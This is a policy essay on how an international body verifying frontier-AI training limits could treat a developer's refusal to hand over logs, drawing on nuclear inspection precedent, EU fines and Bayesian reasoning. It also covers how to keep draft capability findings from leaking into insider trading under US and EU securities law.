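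North Korea tested this power within a year of accepting inspections in April 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors' samples pointed to several operations over a longer period, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it declared. American satellite images showed two sites near the Yongbyon nuclear complex that appeared to store waste from this work, and analysing the waste could have helped settle the question. North Korea refused to let inspectors in, saying the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme.

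In February 1993 the Agency formally requested a special inspection of the two sites, and the Board backed the request. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement and that the Agency could not verify that it had not diverted material. The Board reported this to the Security Council, which in May called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and comply with the agreement.

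All four conditions for an adverse inference were arguably present. North Korea controlled the sites, the waste was relevant, the Agency had made a specific request, and the excuse looked weak given the laboratory results. But the Board could refer the case without claiming to know how much plutonium North Korea had or ruling out that the sites had a military use. An inference would have required it to take a position on both, in front of governments that disagreed about how to respond.

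The Agency did not get the evidence by making the finding. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June 1993 but did not open the sites for the special inspection. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Agency could report what it did not know, but only governments with enough influence over North Korea could have changed its decision to refuse the inspection.

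A similar power would suit the finding body, whose inspectors would already have to list any questions they could not answer. But the agreement would have to attach a consequence to an unanswered question, such as a 60-day pause in training. Otherwise, Firm A could continue training. The main risk is that the finding body might declare a question unanswered whenever a decision was politically awkward. A firm that had cooperated fully could then face a pause because its inspectors were indecisive. The consequence should apply only if a question is unanswered because the firm refused to disclose evidence, and the finding body should have to identify the evidence it requested but did not receive.

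### Fines for withholding information

The EU's AI Act makes refusal itself punishable. The European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model that intentionally or negligently fails to answer a request for information, gives an incorrect or misleading answer, or denies the Commission access to evaluate the model. The fine can reach 3% of the provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

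A fine has an advantage for a developer whose model is below the trigger, because the finding body does not have to suggest anything false about the model. But a fine leaves State Y as uncertain as before unless it persuades Firm A to answer, which depends on how much Firm A would lose by answering.

Suppose Firm A has a turnover of €40 billion, so the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. If its model is above the trigger, disclosure leads to a halt that would cost it €5 billion, so it would rather pay the fine. If its model is below the trigger, the only downside of disclosure is the risk of a leak. If it values that risk at €300 million, a fine of €400 million would be enough to persuade it to answer. The fine therefore works best on developers whose models are below the trigger. This is still useful, because each developer that answers makes the remaining refusals more suspicious.

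### How much a refusal should change the odds

Suppose that before its request, the finding body thinks there is a 20% chance that Firm A's model has crossed the trigger. It also estimates how often developers refuse such requests. All the rates here are invented because the body does not exist, so there is no record of refusals.

In response to an ordinary request, 80% of developers above the trigger refuse, as do 60% of those below it, who fear for their trade secrets. When the request comes through a protected channel that developers trust, such as a test on isolated machines that release only the score, 60% of developers above the trigger still refuse, but only 10% of those below it do. The table applies these rates to 100 developers in Firm A's position, 20 of which have crossed the trigger.

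| | Ordinary request | Trusted protected channel |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by the 20 developers above the trigger | 16 | 12 |
| Refusals by the 80 developers below the trigger | 48 | 8 |
| All refusals | 64 | 20 |
| Chance that a developer that refuses is above the trigger | 16 of 64, or 25% | 12 of 20, or 60% |

If Firm A refuses the ordinary request, the chance that it is above the trigger rises only from 20% to 25%, which would hardly justify a conclusion about its model. If it refuses when it could have used the protected channel, the chance rises to 60%. Developers above the trigger are less likely to refuse when the channel is available, but a refusal is much stronger evidence because protection for secrets removes most of the reasons that developers below the trigger have to refuse.

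After a refusal, the finding body updates the odds that a developer is above the trigger by multiplying them by the ratio between the two refusal rates. Under the ordinary request, a developer above the trigger is 1.33 times as likely to refuse as one below it (80 ÷ 60). With the protected channel, it is six times as likely (60 ÷ 10). A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by six gives 6 to 4, or 60%.

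Other evidence can be added in the same way. Suppose the compute records also show an unexplained training run, and such runs are three times as common among developers above the trigger as among those below it, whether or not they refuse requests. The odds then rise from 6:4 to 18:4, a probability of about 82%. With only the ordinary request, the refusal and the run together would give 50%. The judges in *Corfu Channel* reached their conclusion about Albania in roughly this way, by combining several facts that would have been weak on their own.

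A trusted channel can also lead developers to disclose by changing what others assume about those that stay silent. A developer whose model scores 40% wants to use the channel so that nobody mistakes its model for one that scores 85%. Once it does, the average score among the silent developers rises, so a developer whose model scores 60% has more reason to disclose too. Fear of leaks stops this process early, because the developer at 60% may prefer some suspicion to the risk of exposing its training method.

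The result depends on how far developers trust the channel. If 30% of those below the trigger still refused to use it, a refusal would raise the chance only to 33%. Firm A may doubt a channel that its designers consider secure, especially if State Y's intelligence service might attack it. The finding body could judge Firm A's objections partly by what the firm said beforehand. If Firm A helped to design the channel and raised no concerns, a later claim that it is unsafe would be hard to believe, as Canada's objections were when it rejected protective rules based on its own proposal.

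The finding body could also eventually replace the invented rates with real ones. Some of the models that developers refused to show would later go on sale, and the body could test them to see how many had been above the trigger. The record would be small because few companies train models at this level, and it would be incomplete because developers might never sell their most capable models.

### If the state is the one that refuses

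The finding body should infer little about Firm A from non-disclosure if the firm wanted to disclose and State X stopped it, for example by classifying the logs or refusing an export licence. If State X blocks half of all such requests, whatever the model's score, its refusal is no evidence of the score, and the chance that the score is above the trigger stays at 20%. The finding body should report that it cannot verify the score.

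State X's refusal would be evidence of a high score if its officials knew the score and blocked disclosure only when scores were high. The finding body could check for this pattern in how State X had treated earlier requests. If a state had let inspectors see logs when the score was 40% and 60%, but refused on security grounds when it was 78%, the body would have some reason to infer that the next score was higher.

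The finding body could ask Firm A for a sealed written answer before State X responds, to establish which of them refused. But Firm A might agree to disclose only because it knows that State X will refuse. The consequence of an unanswered question should therefore not depend on proving who was at fault. A temporary pause would apply to the model whichever of them refused. Similarly, the OPCW's rules forbid a state from using secrecy to hide a violation, whoever owns the secret.

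The pause is hard on Firm A if it is willing to disclose, because it would have to stop training due to its government's decision. State X should compensate the firm, since State X can end the pause by offering another way to answer the question. Without a pause, State X could shield Firm A indefinitely by refusing disclosure on its behalf.

### The risk of halting an innocent developer

Even with the trusted channel, if the finding body halted all 20 developers that refuse, it would wrongly stop the 8 (40%) that are below the trigger. With the ordinary request, it would wrongly stop 48 of 64 (75%). An agreement that permits adverse inferences without first protecting trade secrets would therefore mostly punish developers that had kept within the limit.

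Whether a 60% chance is enough depends on how the states weigh the harm of a missed crossing against that of a wrongful halt. If they consider a missed crossing twice as harmful, they should halt training when the chance of a crossing is above one in three, so 60% is enough and 25% is not. Both figures would fall far short of the standard in *Corfu Channel*, which required proof that left no room for reasonable doubt.

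States could resolve this by setting different standards of proof for different steps. A 60% chance that the model had crossed the trigger might justify a pause of a few weeks and a second request, while a formal capability finding would need closer to 90%. The finding body would need evidence besides the refusal before declaring that the model had crossed the trigger. The WTO panel similarly insisted that Brazil produce some evidence about the loan. However, Firm A could not use the lack of other evidence to avoid the pause.

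Firm A should also have a chance to change its mind. Some refusals come from a cautious lawyer who does not want to set a precedent, or from a board that does not yet understand the consequences. A written warning that lists the missing logs, explains the likely inference and allows ten days to respond would reverse many of these refusals with little effort. The WTO's appeal judges recommended a similar warning, partly because it encourages parties to hand over the information.

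Rivals might also try to exploit the rule. State Y could press the finding body to ask Firm A for its most valuable secrets, expecting Firm A either to reveal them or to have an inference drawn against it. So only the finding body should be able to make requests, and an independent official should check that each one is necessary. If a request fails this check, the finding body should draw no inference from Firm A's refusal.

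### Why a guilty developer may prefer the inference

If Firm A's model has crossed the trigger, Firm A may be better off refusing to disclose, even when it knows the finding body will draw an adverse inference. Suppose the logs show a score of 92%, a dangerous ability that nobody asked about, and two earlier versions that also crossed the trigger. Disclosure would lead to a halt, a scandal and perhaps a penalty for the earlier versions. An adverse inference would lead to the same halt, but the public would learn only that the model was probably above 80%. Firm A could also keep its method secret and complain that it had lost on a technicality.

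The inference is also a poor substitute for the evidence. Inspectors would not learn about the dangerous ability or the two earlier versions, so State X would not know what safeguards the model needed. A finding based on the logs might justify restricting who can use the model as well as halting its training.

Refusing therefore has to be worse for Firm A than disclosing, even when the logs are damaging. The agreement could impose both a halt and a fine that rises each week, and lift them only once inspectors have seen the logs. It could also reduce the penalty for earlier violations if Firm A reports them promptly. But a harsher penalty for refusal would also apply to developers that refuse for innocent reasons. It would be easier to defend once the protected channel was working and few developers still refused for those reasons.

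Firm A might produce the logs late. If information is missing because a party unreasonably refused to cooperate, WTO rules for some subsidy disputes discourage panels from seeking it when it would help that party. This stops companies and governments from holding back evidence until they see how the case is going. A finding body should be more lenient, because it needs to know what the model can do now, and a halt based on an inference that the logs disprove would help nobody. It could accept the late logs, check them more carefully for signs of alteration, and still make Firm A pay the fine for the delay.

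## Capability findings as inside information in financial markets

A halt would cost Firm A's investors money, whether the finding body relied on the firm's logs or on its refusal to produce them. Anyone who learned of the finding early could sell Firm A's shares to a buyer who had not. The body therefore has to keep its verdict secret as well as the evidence. Far more people would be tempted to exploit the verdict than a training method, because they could profit from it without knowing anything about AI.

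### What counts as inside information

American law calls inside information "material nonpublic information". Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. When an event may not happen, courts consider both its probability and the size of its effect. Suppose investors put the chance of a halt at 5%, and a halt would cut Firm A's share price by 20%. A draft finding that raises the chance to 70% should lower the price by about 13%, which almost any investor would consider important.

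The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation (MAR) sets four conditions for "inside information", which ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, lists in its *Consultation Paper on MAR Guidelines on Delayed Disclosure* (2026). The information must not be public, must relate directly or indirectly to a company that has issued securities or to the securities themselves, must be precise, and must be likely to significantly affect prices if made public.

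The two tests differ for unlikely events. In *Geltl v Daimler* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a future event must have a realistic prospect of happening, however large its effect. A 10% chance of a permanent halt might therefore be material in New York but not precise enough in Frankfurt. The difference matters less once a draft finding exists, because the Court also held that an intermediate step can itself be inside information. A draft finding of "not met" could also qualify if investors had been expecting a halt.

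### Who could trade on a draft finding

| What someone could trade | Likely effect of a halt at Firm A | Who might know early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A's shares and bonds | They fall | Assessors, Firm A's staff, officials of State X |
| Firm B's shares | They rise if customers switch, or fall if investors expect Firm B to be next | Council delegates, including State Y's |
| Shares in chip makers, data-centre owners and power companies | They fall if Firm A cancels orders | Firm A's purchasing staff and the suppliers they warn |
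| Prediction-market contracts on Firm A's next release | A bet on "no" pays out | Anyone in the other rows |

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. If a contract paying $1 on a release by June costs 70 cents, someone who knows about a halt that will delay the release past June can buy the opposite side for about 30 cents and more than triple her money.

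Trading in a different company's shares can also be illegal. In 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that a buyer was about to acquire his employer, and bought options on a similar company, Incyte. An American jury found him liable for insider trading in 2024. Medivation's policy barred staff from using its secrets to trade in other companies, which helped the case against him. The finding body should therefore name rivals and suppliers in its trading rules. European law already covers information that relates to a company only indirectly.

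### How far AI news has moved prices

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which removed almost $600 billion from the chip maker's market value. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek's R1 model, a sign that developers might need fewer chips than expected. Shares in Constellation Energy, an American power company, fell about 21% the same day. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day.

DeepSeek released R1 a week before Nvidia's shares fell sharply in January 2025, so investors took days to decide what public information meant. Someone who had known about the release in advance could easily have mistimed the trade. A capability finding would be easier to trade on, because its meaning is plain and the insider may know when it will be published.

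In early 2026, other companies' shares fell sharply after announcements by Anthropic. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, lost about 16% on 3 February, days after Anthropic released tools for legal work. IBM lost about 13% on 23 February, after Anthropic described how its Claude model could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many IBM customers use. Anthropic had no listed shares, so an employee who wanted to profit from either announcement would have had to trade in the affected companies' shares.

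These are among the most dramatic days, and other news affected prices on each of them, so they are weak evidence of the typical effect of an AI announcement. None of them involved a halt. The nearest case is the US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two models, but Anthropic had no share price from which to measure the damage.

Several developers have listed shares. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft trade in New York, and Tencent and Alibaba trade in Hong Kong, where the smaller Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in January 2026. In October Reuters described Anthropic and OpenAI as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major public share offerings. Investors could already bet on them indirectly, since Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet own parts of Anthropic. A halt at either developer would affect these companies' shares less than the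 developer's own.

### Trading by people with inside knowledge

The clearest case at an AI developer involves prediction markets. In February 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee after an internal investigation found that the employee had used confidential information to trade on them, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

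The same article reports that the analytics firm Unusual Whales found 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts on the prediction market Polymarket, all on events at OpenAI. In one cluster, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI announced its web browser. The timing is suspicious, but some of the bettors may have been following rumours or copying one another, and public transaction records do not show who owns an account.

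American prosecutors have charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he used internal data to bet on what people were searching for on Google, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026). CoinGeek's *Google worker faces charges over $1.2M in Polymarket trades* reports that he allegedly risked about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. The allegations concern search data, not AI models.

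Auditors, like AI inspectors, learn the secrets of companies that do not employ them. An employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faces charges over Polymarket bets on companies the firm audits (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*). For decades, auditors have worked under strict rules on investing in their clients, whereas AI evaluation is a young profession without common rules.

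### Government secrets in American law

To prove insider trading under American law, prosecutors usually have to show that someone breached a duty. Under the misappropriation theory, which the Supreme Court accepted in 1997, a person commits fraud by trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. An assessor who promised the finding body secrecy and then sold Firm A's shares would fit this theory well.

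Insider trading law fits less well if the assessor passes the information on. She is ordinarily liable only if she receives a personal benefit, which can include the satisfaction of making a gift to a friend or relative. Suppose she describes the draft to an investment analyst she barely knows, because she thinks the public should be warned about the model. She gains nothing, so she and the analyst may both escape liability, even if his fund makes $50 million.

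Prosecutors have tried to avoid this requirement by using other fraud laws. In *United States v. Blaszczak*, they accused the consultant David Blaszczak of obtaining a federal health agency's plans to change its payments for treatments and passing them to a hedge fund. The jury acquitted the defendants of ordinary insider trading but convicted them under fraud and theft statutes. An appeals court at first upheld the convictions, holding that the agency's plans were "property" and that the personal benefit test did not apply to these offences (Dechert, 2023).

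The Supreme Court sent the case back after deciding in *Kelly v. United States* (2020) that officials who misuse regulatory power do not necessarily take property. On 27 December 2022 a divided appeals court reversed itself. Morrison Foerster's *Second Circuit Nixes Theory of Insider Trading on Confidential Government Agency Information* summarises the new holding that an agency's confidential information about a regulatory decision it has not yet made is neither "property" nor a "thing of value" under the relevant statutes.

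A draft capability finding looks much like the health agency's plans, since it is an unpublished decision on whether to restrict a company. But it would also contain Firm A's test score, and the Supreme Court has long treated a company's confidential business information as property. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the trader took something from Firm A. This argument would be weaker if the trader knew that a halt was coming but had never seen the score. It is also unsettled whether American courts would treat an international body's plans like those of a federal agency.

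Congress closed part of the gap for U.S. officials with the STOCK Act of 2012. The act confirms that members of Congress, federal employees and judges owe a duty of trust that bars them from trading on secrets they learn at work. If State X were the United States, the act would cover the American official who received Firm A's draft, but not the finding body's staff or State Y's delegate.

Under European law, insider dealing does not require a breach of duty or a personal benefit. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation (MAR) bars anyone who has inside information from trading on it if they know, or ought to know, that it is inside information. The rule applies wherever the trader is, but only to financial instruments with a link to European markets. An assessor who sold Firm A's shares would be covered if the shares were traded in Frankfurt, but probably not if they were traded only in New York.

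### When the source is an international official

An official's immunity would make these laws harder to enforce, but it usually covers only official acts. Selling shares from a personal account is hardly an official act, so a court could probably hear a case against an assessor who traded for herself. If she leaked the draft in a meeting with State Y's delegate, she could claim immunity by arguing that talking to delegates was part of her job.

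Obtaining evidence may be a bigger obstacle to prosecution than immunity. National courts usually cannot compel an international organisation to produce its files, so a prosecutor could see that the assessor sold shares on Tuesday but could not demand the log showing that she opened the draft on Monday. The finding body would have to hand over the log voluntarily, and it might refuse because disclosure would be embarrassing.

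The chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, has a policy that covers private gain but was not written with share trading in mind. The policy is mainly concerned with unauthorised disclosure, but it adds that a breach can be associated with "misuse of information to gain a personal advantage". When investigators judge how serious a breach was, they consider any private advantage that someone gained through the disclosure or later misuse. An inspector who sells shares because of what she learned, but tells no one, has disclosed nothing and could argue that she committed no breach.

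The finding body could avoid that argument by making trading itself a breach. Each person with access would sign a promise not to trade or help anyone else trade, which would also strengthen an American misappropriation case. The treaty could declare that immunity never covers personal trading, so nobody would have to decide whether to waive it, and require the body to give access logs to prosecutors. Member states would also have to make such trading a crime for their own delegates, because the body cannot discipline a diplomat.

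### When Firm A has to tell investors

A listed developer might have to publish a draft that the treaty requires it to keep secret. The conflict is milder in the United States, where companies have no general duty to publish material information immediately. A developer there could usually stay silent about a draft, as long as it did not mislead investors or trade in its own shares. However, certain events require a prompt report, and stock exchanges have their own disclosure rules.

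A company that offers shares to the public must tell buyers the material facts. If Firm A received a draft finding a week before its offering, it could publish the draft and breach the treaty, sell shares without disclosing the draft and breach securities law, or postpone the sale. Only postponing would be lawful, but investors would ask the reason for the delay.

European law is stricter because MAR requires a company to publish inside information that directly concerns it as soon as possible. Until 2026, the same definition of inside information governed both this duty and the trading ban, so once Firm A's draft was precise enough to bar trading, Firm A also had to publish it unless it met the conditions for delay. Annunziata (2026) notes in *Protracted Processes and the Timing of Disclosure After the Listing Act* that companies responded by systematically delaying publication.

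Since 5 June 2026, the EU's Listing Act has required companies to publish only the final event in a "protracted process", one that unfolds in stages. They must keep the earlier steps confidential, and the ban on insider dealing still applies to those steps. *Inside Information in Protracted Processes after the Listing Act* (Ferrarini and Gargantini, 2026) describes this as a two-step model that separates that ban from the duty to disclose.

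A list of final events came into force on 19 July, according to Ganado Advocates' *Publication of EU delegated regulations supplementing the Market Abuse Regulation*. The entry closest to a capability finding covers administrative proceedings. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) require a company to publish as soon as possible after the authority formally informs it of the final decision, even if the company can appeal. Exchanges of draft decisions do not trigger this duty, even when a draft is itself inside information.

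If this entry applies, Firm A may keep the draft secret, and most of the conflict disappears. It may not apply, because the finding body is not obviously a "competent authority", a term that normally means a national or EU regulator. But the list is not exhaustive, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2026) lets companies rely on similar entries for processes that are not listed. Firm A would have to justify its choice if its securities regulator asked, so the treaty must let that regulator see enough of the file to judge.

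The company must also take part in the process. The regulation describes a protracted process as one whose steps a company must perform "at least in part". Annunziata reads this to mean that the company has to perform some of the steps but need not control the outcome. Firm A meets this requirement if it answers requests and hosts inspectors. If it refused all cooperation and the body judged its model from outside evidence, Firm A might have performed no step. The ordinary rule would then apply, and Firm A would have to publish the draft as soon as it learned of it, which is earlier than if it had cooperated.

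### Where the European rules still conflict with secrecy

The new rules leave a problem between the final decision and its publication. Suppose the finding body formally tells Firm A on Monday that its model has met the trigger, but plans to publish the finding on Friday. Under MAR, Firm A has to disclose the information as soon as possible after Monday's notice. It may delay only if immediate disclosure is likely to harm its legitimate interests, the information does not contrast with its latest public statement on the subject, and it can keep the information confidential.

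ESMA has proposed to recognise a secrecy order from a public authority as a legitimate interest in delaying disclosure. Its draft guidelines cover authorities of EU member states, the EU itself and other countries, but not international bodies. State X could solve this problem by issuing the order itself. FESE (2026), the federation of European stock exchanges, warned ESMA that companies might interpret this ground for delay too broadly, and asked for clearer guidance on when they must eventually publish. It added that investors can often assess the news without every detail.

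An order from State X would satisfy only one of the three conditions for delaying disclosure. Firm A still could not delay if the information contrasted with its earlier public statements, which include podcasts, social media posts and advertisements. One example of such a contrast in the Commission's annexes is a company's discovery that it will miss a deadline it has announced for a product under development. If Firm A's chief executive had said on a podcast that the new model would be ready in March, and the halt made that impossible, Firm A could not lawfully delay disclosure and would have to break either the treaty or European law.

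A leak creates the same conflict earlier. If a rumour about the draft is accurate enough to show that the information is no longer confidential, MAR requires Firm A to publish as soon as possible, even though the draft is only an intermediate step. State Y could exploit this by leaking the draft to a journalist, which would force Firm A to confirm bad news that the finding body might later withdraw.

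Under MAR, if Firm A intentionally gives inspectors inside information in the course of its work, it must publish that information at the same time, unless the inspectors owe a duty of confidentiality. The duty can come from law, regulations, articles of association or a contract. It is unclear whether an international body's staff rules would count, so each inspector should also sign a confidentiality agreement with Firm A.

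The treaty could remove most of these conflicts with two clauses. One would require the body to notify Firm A of a final finding at the same time as it published the finding, so Firm A would have no period in which to delay disclosure. The other would allow Firm A, if a draft leaked, to publish a short agreed statement that a review was under way and that the body had not reached a conclusion. European law might require more if investors needed the draft result to understand the risk, so the EU would have to accept the wording in advance.

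### Safeguards at statistical offices and drug regulators

Other public bodies routinely hold facts that move markets. The table compares their main precautions.

| Safeguard | Existing practice | Difficulty for the finding body |
|---|---|---|
| Trading ban | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bars many of its staff, with their spouses and minor children, from owning shares in companies it regulates | AI affects so many companies that a complete ban could cover most of the stock market |
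| Access log | The FDA records its reviews of new drugs in an internal tracking system | Delegates may discuss the result without opening a file |
| Lock-up | Statistical offices have let journalists read figures in a closed room, without outside contact, until the release time | Delegates may want instructions from their governments before voting |
| Fixed release time | The US Bureau of Labor Statistics announces the date and time of its job figures long in advance | A special date for Firm A would itself be a warning |
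| No early access for officials | Britain's Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers and officials its figures early in 2017 | State X must know early enough to enforce a halt |

A trading ban needs other controls to support it, as the case of the FDA chemist Cheng Yi Liang shows. Liang looked up drug reviews in the agency's tracking system and traded before at least 27 announcements, using accounts in other people's names. He gained more than $3.6 million before his arrest in 2011, and a court sentenced him to five years in prison. The ban did not stop him, but records of what he had viewed could be compared with the trades. The finding body should make that comparison routinely, which would require account disclosures from staff and trading data from exchanges.

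Technical problems can delay a scheduled release and let some firms learn the result before everyone else. On 21 August 2024, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published a revision of employment figures about half an hour late because of such problems. Some financial firms phoned the bureau and got the number before it appeared online. A body that issues capability findings needs a backup way to publish them and an instruction to staff to tell callers nothing about a finding before it is published.

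The body could avoid giving advance warning of a finding by making all its announcements, including "not met" findings and routine notices, at the same hour every second Saturday. Most large stock exchanges are closed then, so investors would have until Monday to read the finding. Prediction markets stay open all weekend, so the trading ban would have to cover them explicitly.

### A timetable for Firm A

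The following schedule assumes the assessors conclude that Firm A's model has met the trigger. The trading ban began when the inspection opened, before anyone knew the result.

| Time | What happens | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, Monday | The assessors complete the draft | 12 assessors and managers |
| Day 1, Tuesday | Firm A and State X receive it; Firm A lists everyone who has seen it and stops trading in its own shares | 15 people at Firm A and 3 officials |
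| Days 1 to 11 | Firm A comments, and a neutral reviewer settles any disputed redactions | The reviewer and 2 advisers |
| Day 12, Saturday, 08:00 UTC | Council delegates read the finding and vote in a closed room without phones | 40 delegates |
| Day 12, 12:00 UTC | The body notifies Firm A and publishes in the same minute | Everyone |
| Day 14, Monday | Stock markets open | |
| Day 15, Tuesday | The trading ban ends, after one full day of trading | |

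The schedule is short because the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know the secret and how long they must keep it. Before the vote, 33 people know it for 11 or 12 days each, or about 375 person-days in total. At an invented rate of one leak or trade per 10,000 person-days, the total risk is about 4%. If the body instead sent the draft to 200 diplomats and advisers for 60 days, the total would be 12,000 person-days and the risk about 70%.

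States would resist the closed room most, because a delegate could not ask his government how to vote on a decision that might cost a national company billions. The states could instead let the chief inspector issue the finding and give the council power to overturn it afterwards in public. Under that arrangement, 40 fewer people would also know the finding early.

The schedule leaves open when Firm A should stop training. If it waits for publication, it will continue for another 12 days to train a model that has probably passed the agreed limit. If it stops on day 1, hundreds of engineers will notice, and the data centre's electricity use may drop enough for outsiders to see. Firm A could run other work that inspectors have approved on the machines, but engineers on the project would still know the run had ended. Since the agreement exists to limit dangerous training, the pause should start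 on day 1, and the body should be ready to publish early.

If the secret gets out on day 5, for example, the body could ask exchanges to suspend trading in Firm A's shares while the firm issues its agreed statement. The council would then meet within 24 hours instead of waiting for Saturday. Firm A would lose the rest of its time to comment, so the body would have to publish the finding as provisional and hear the firm's objections afterwards.
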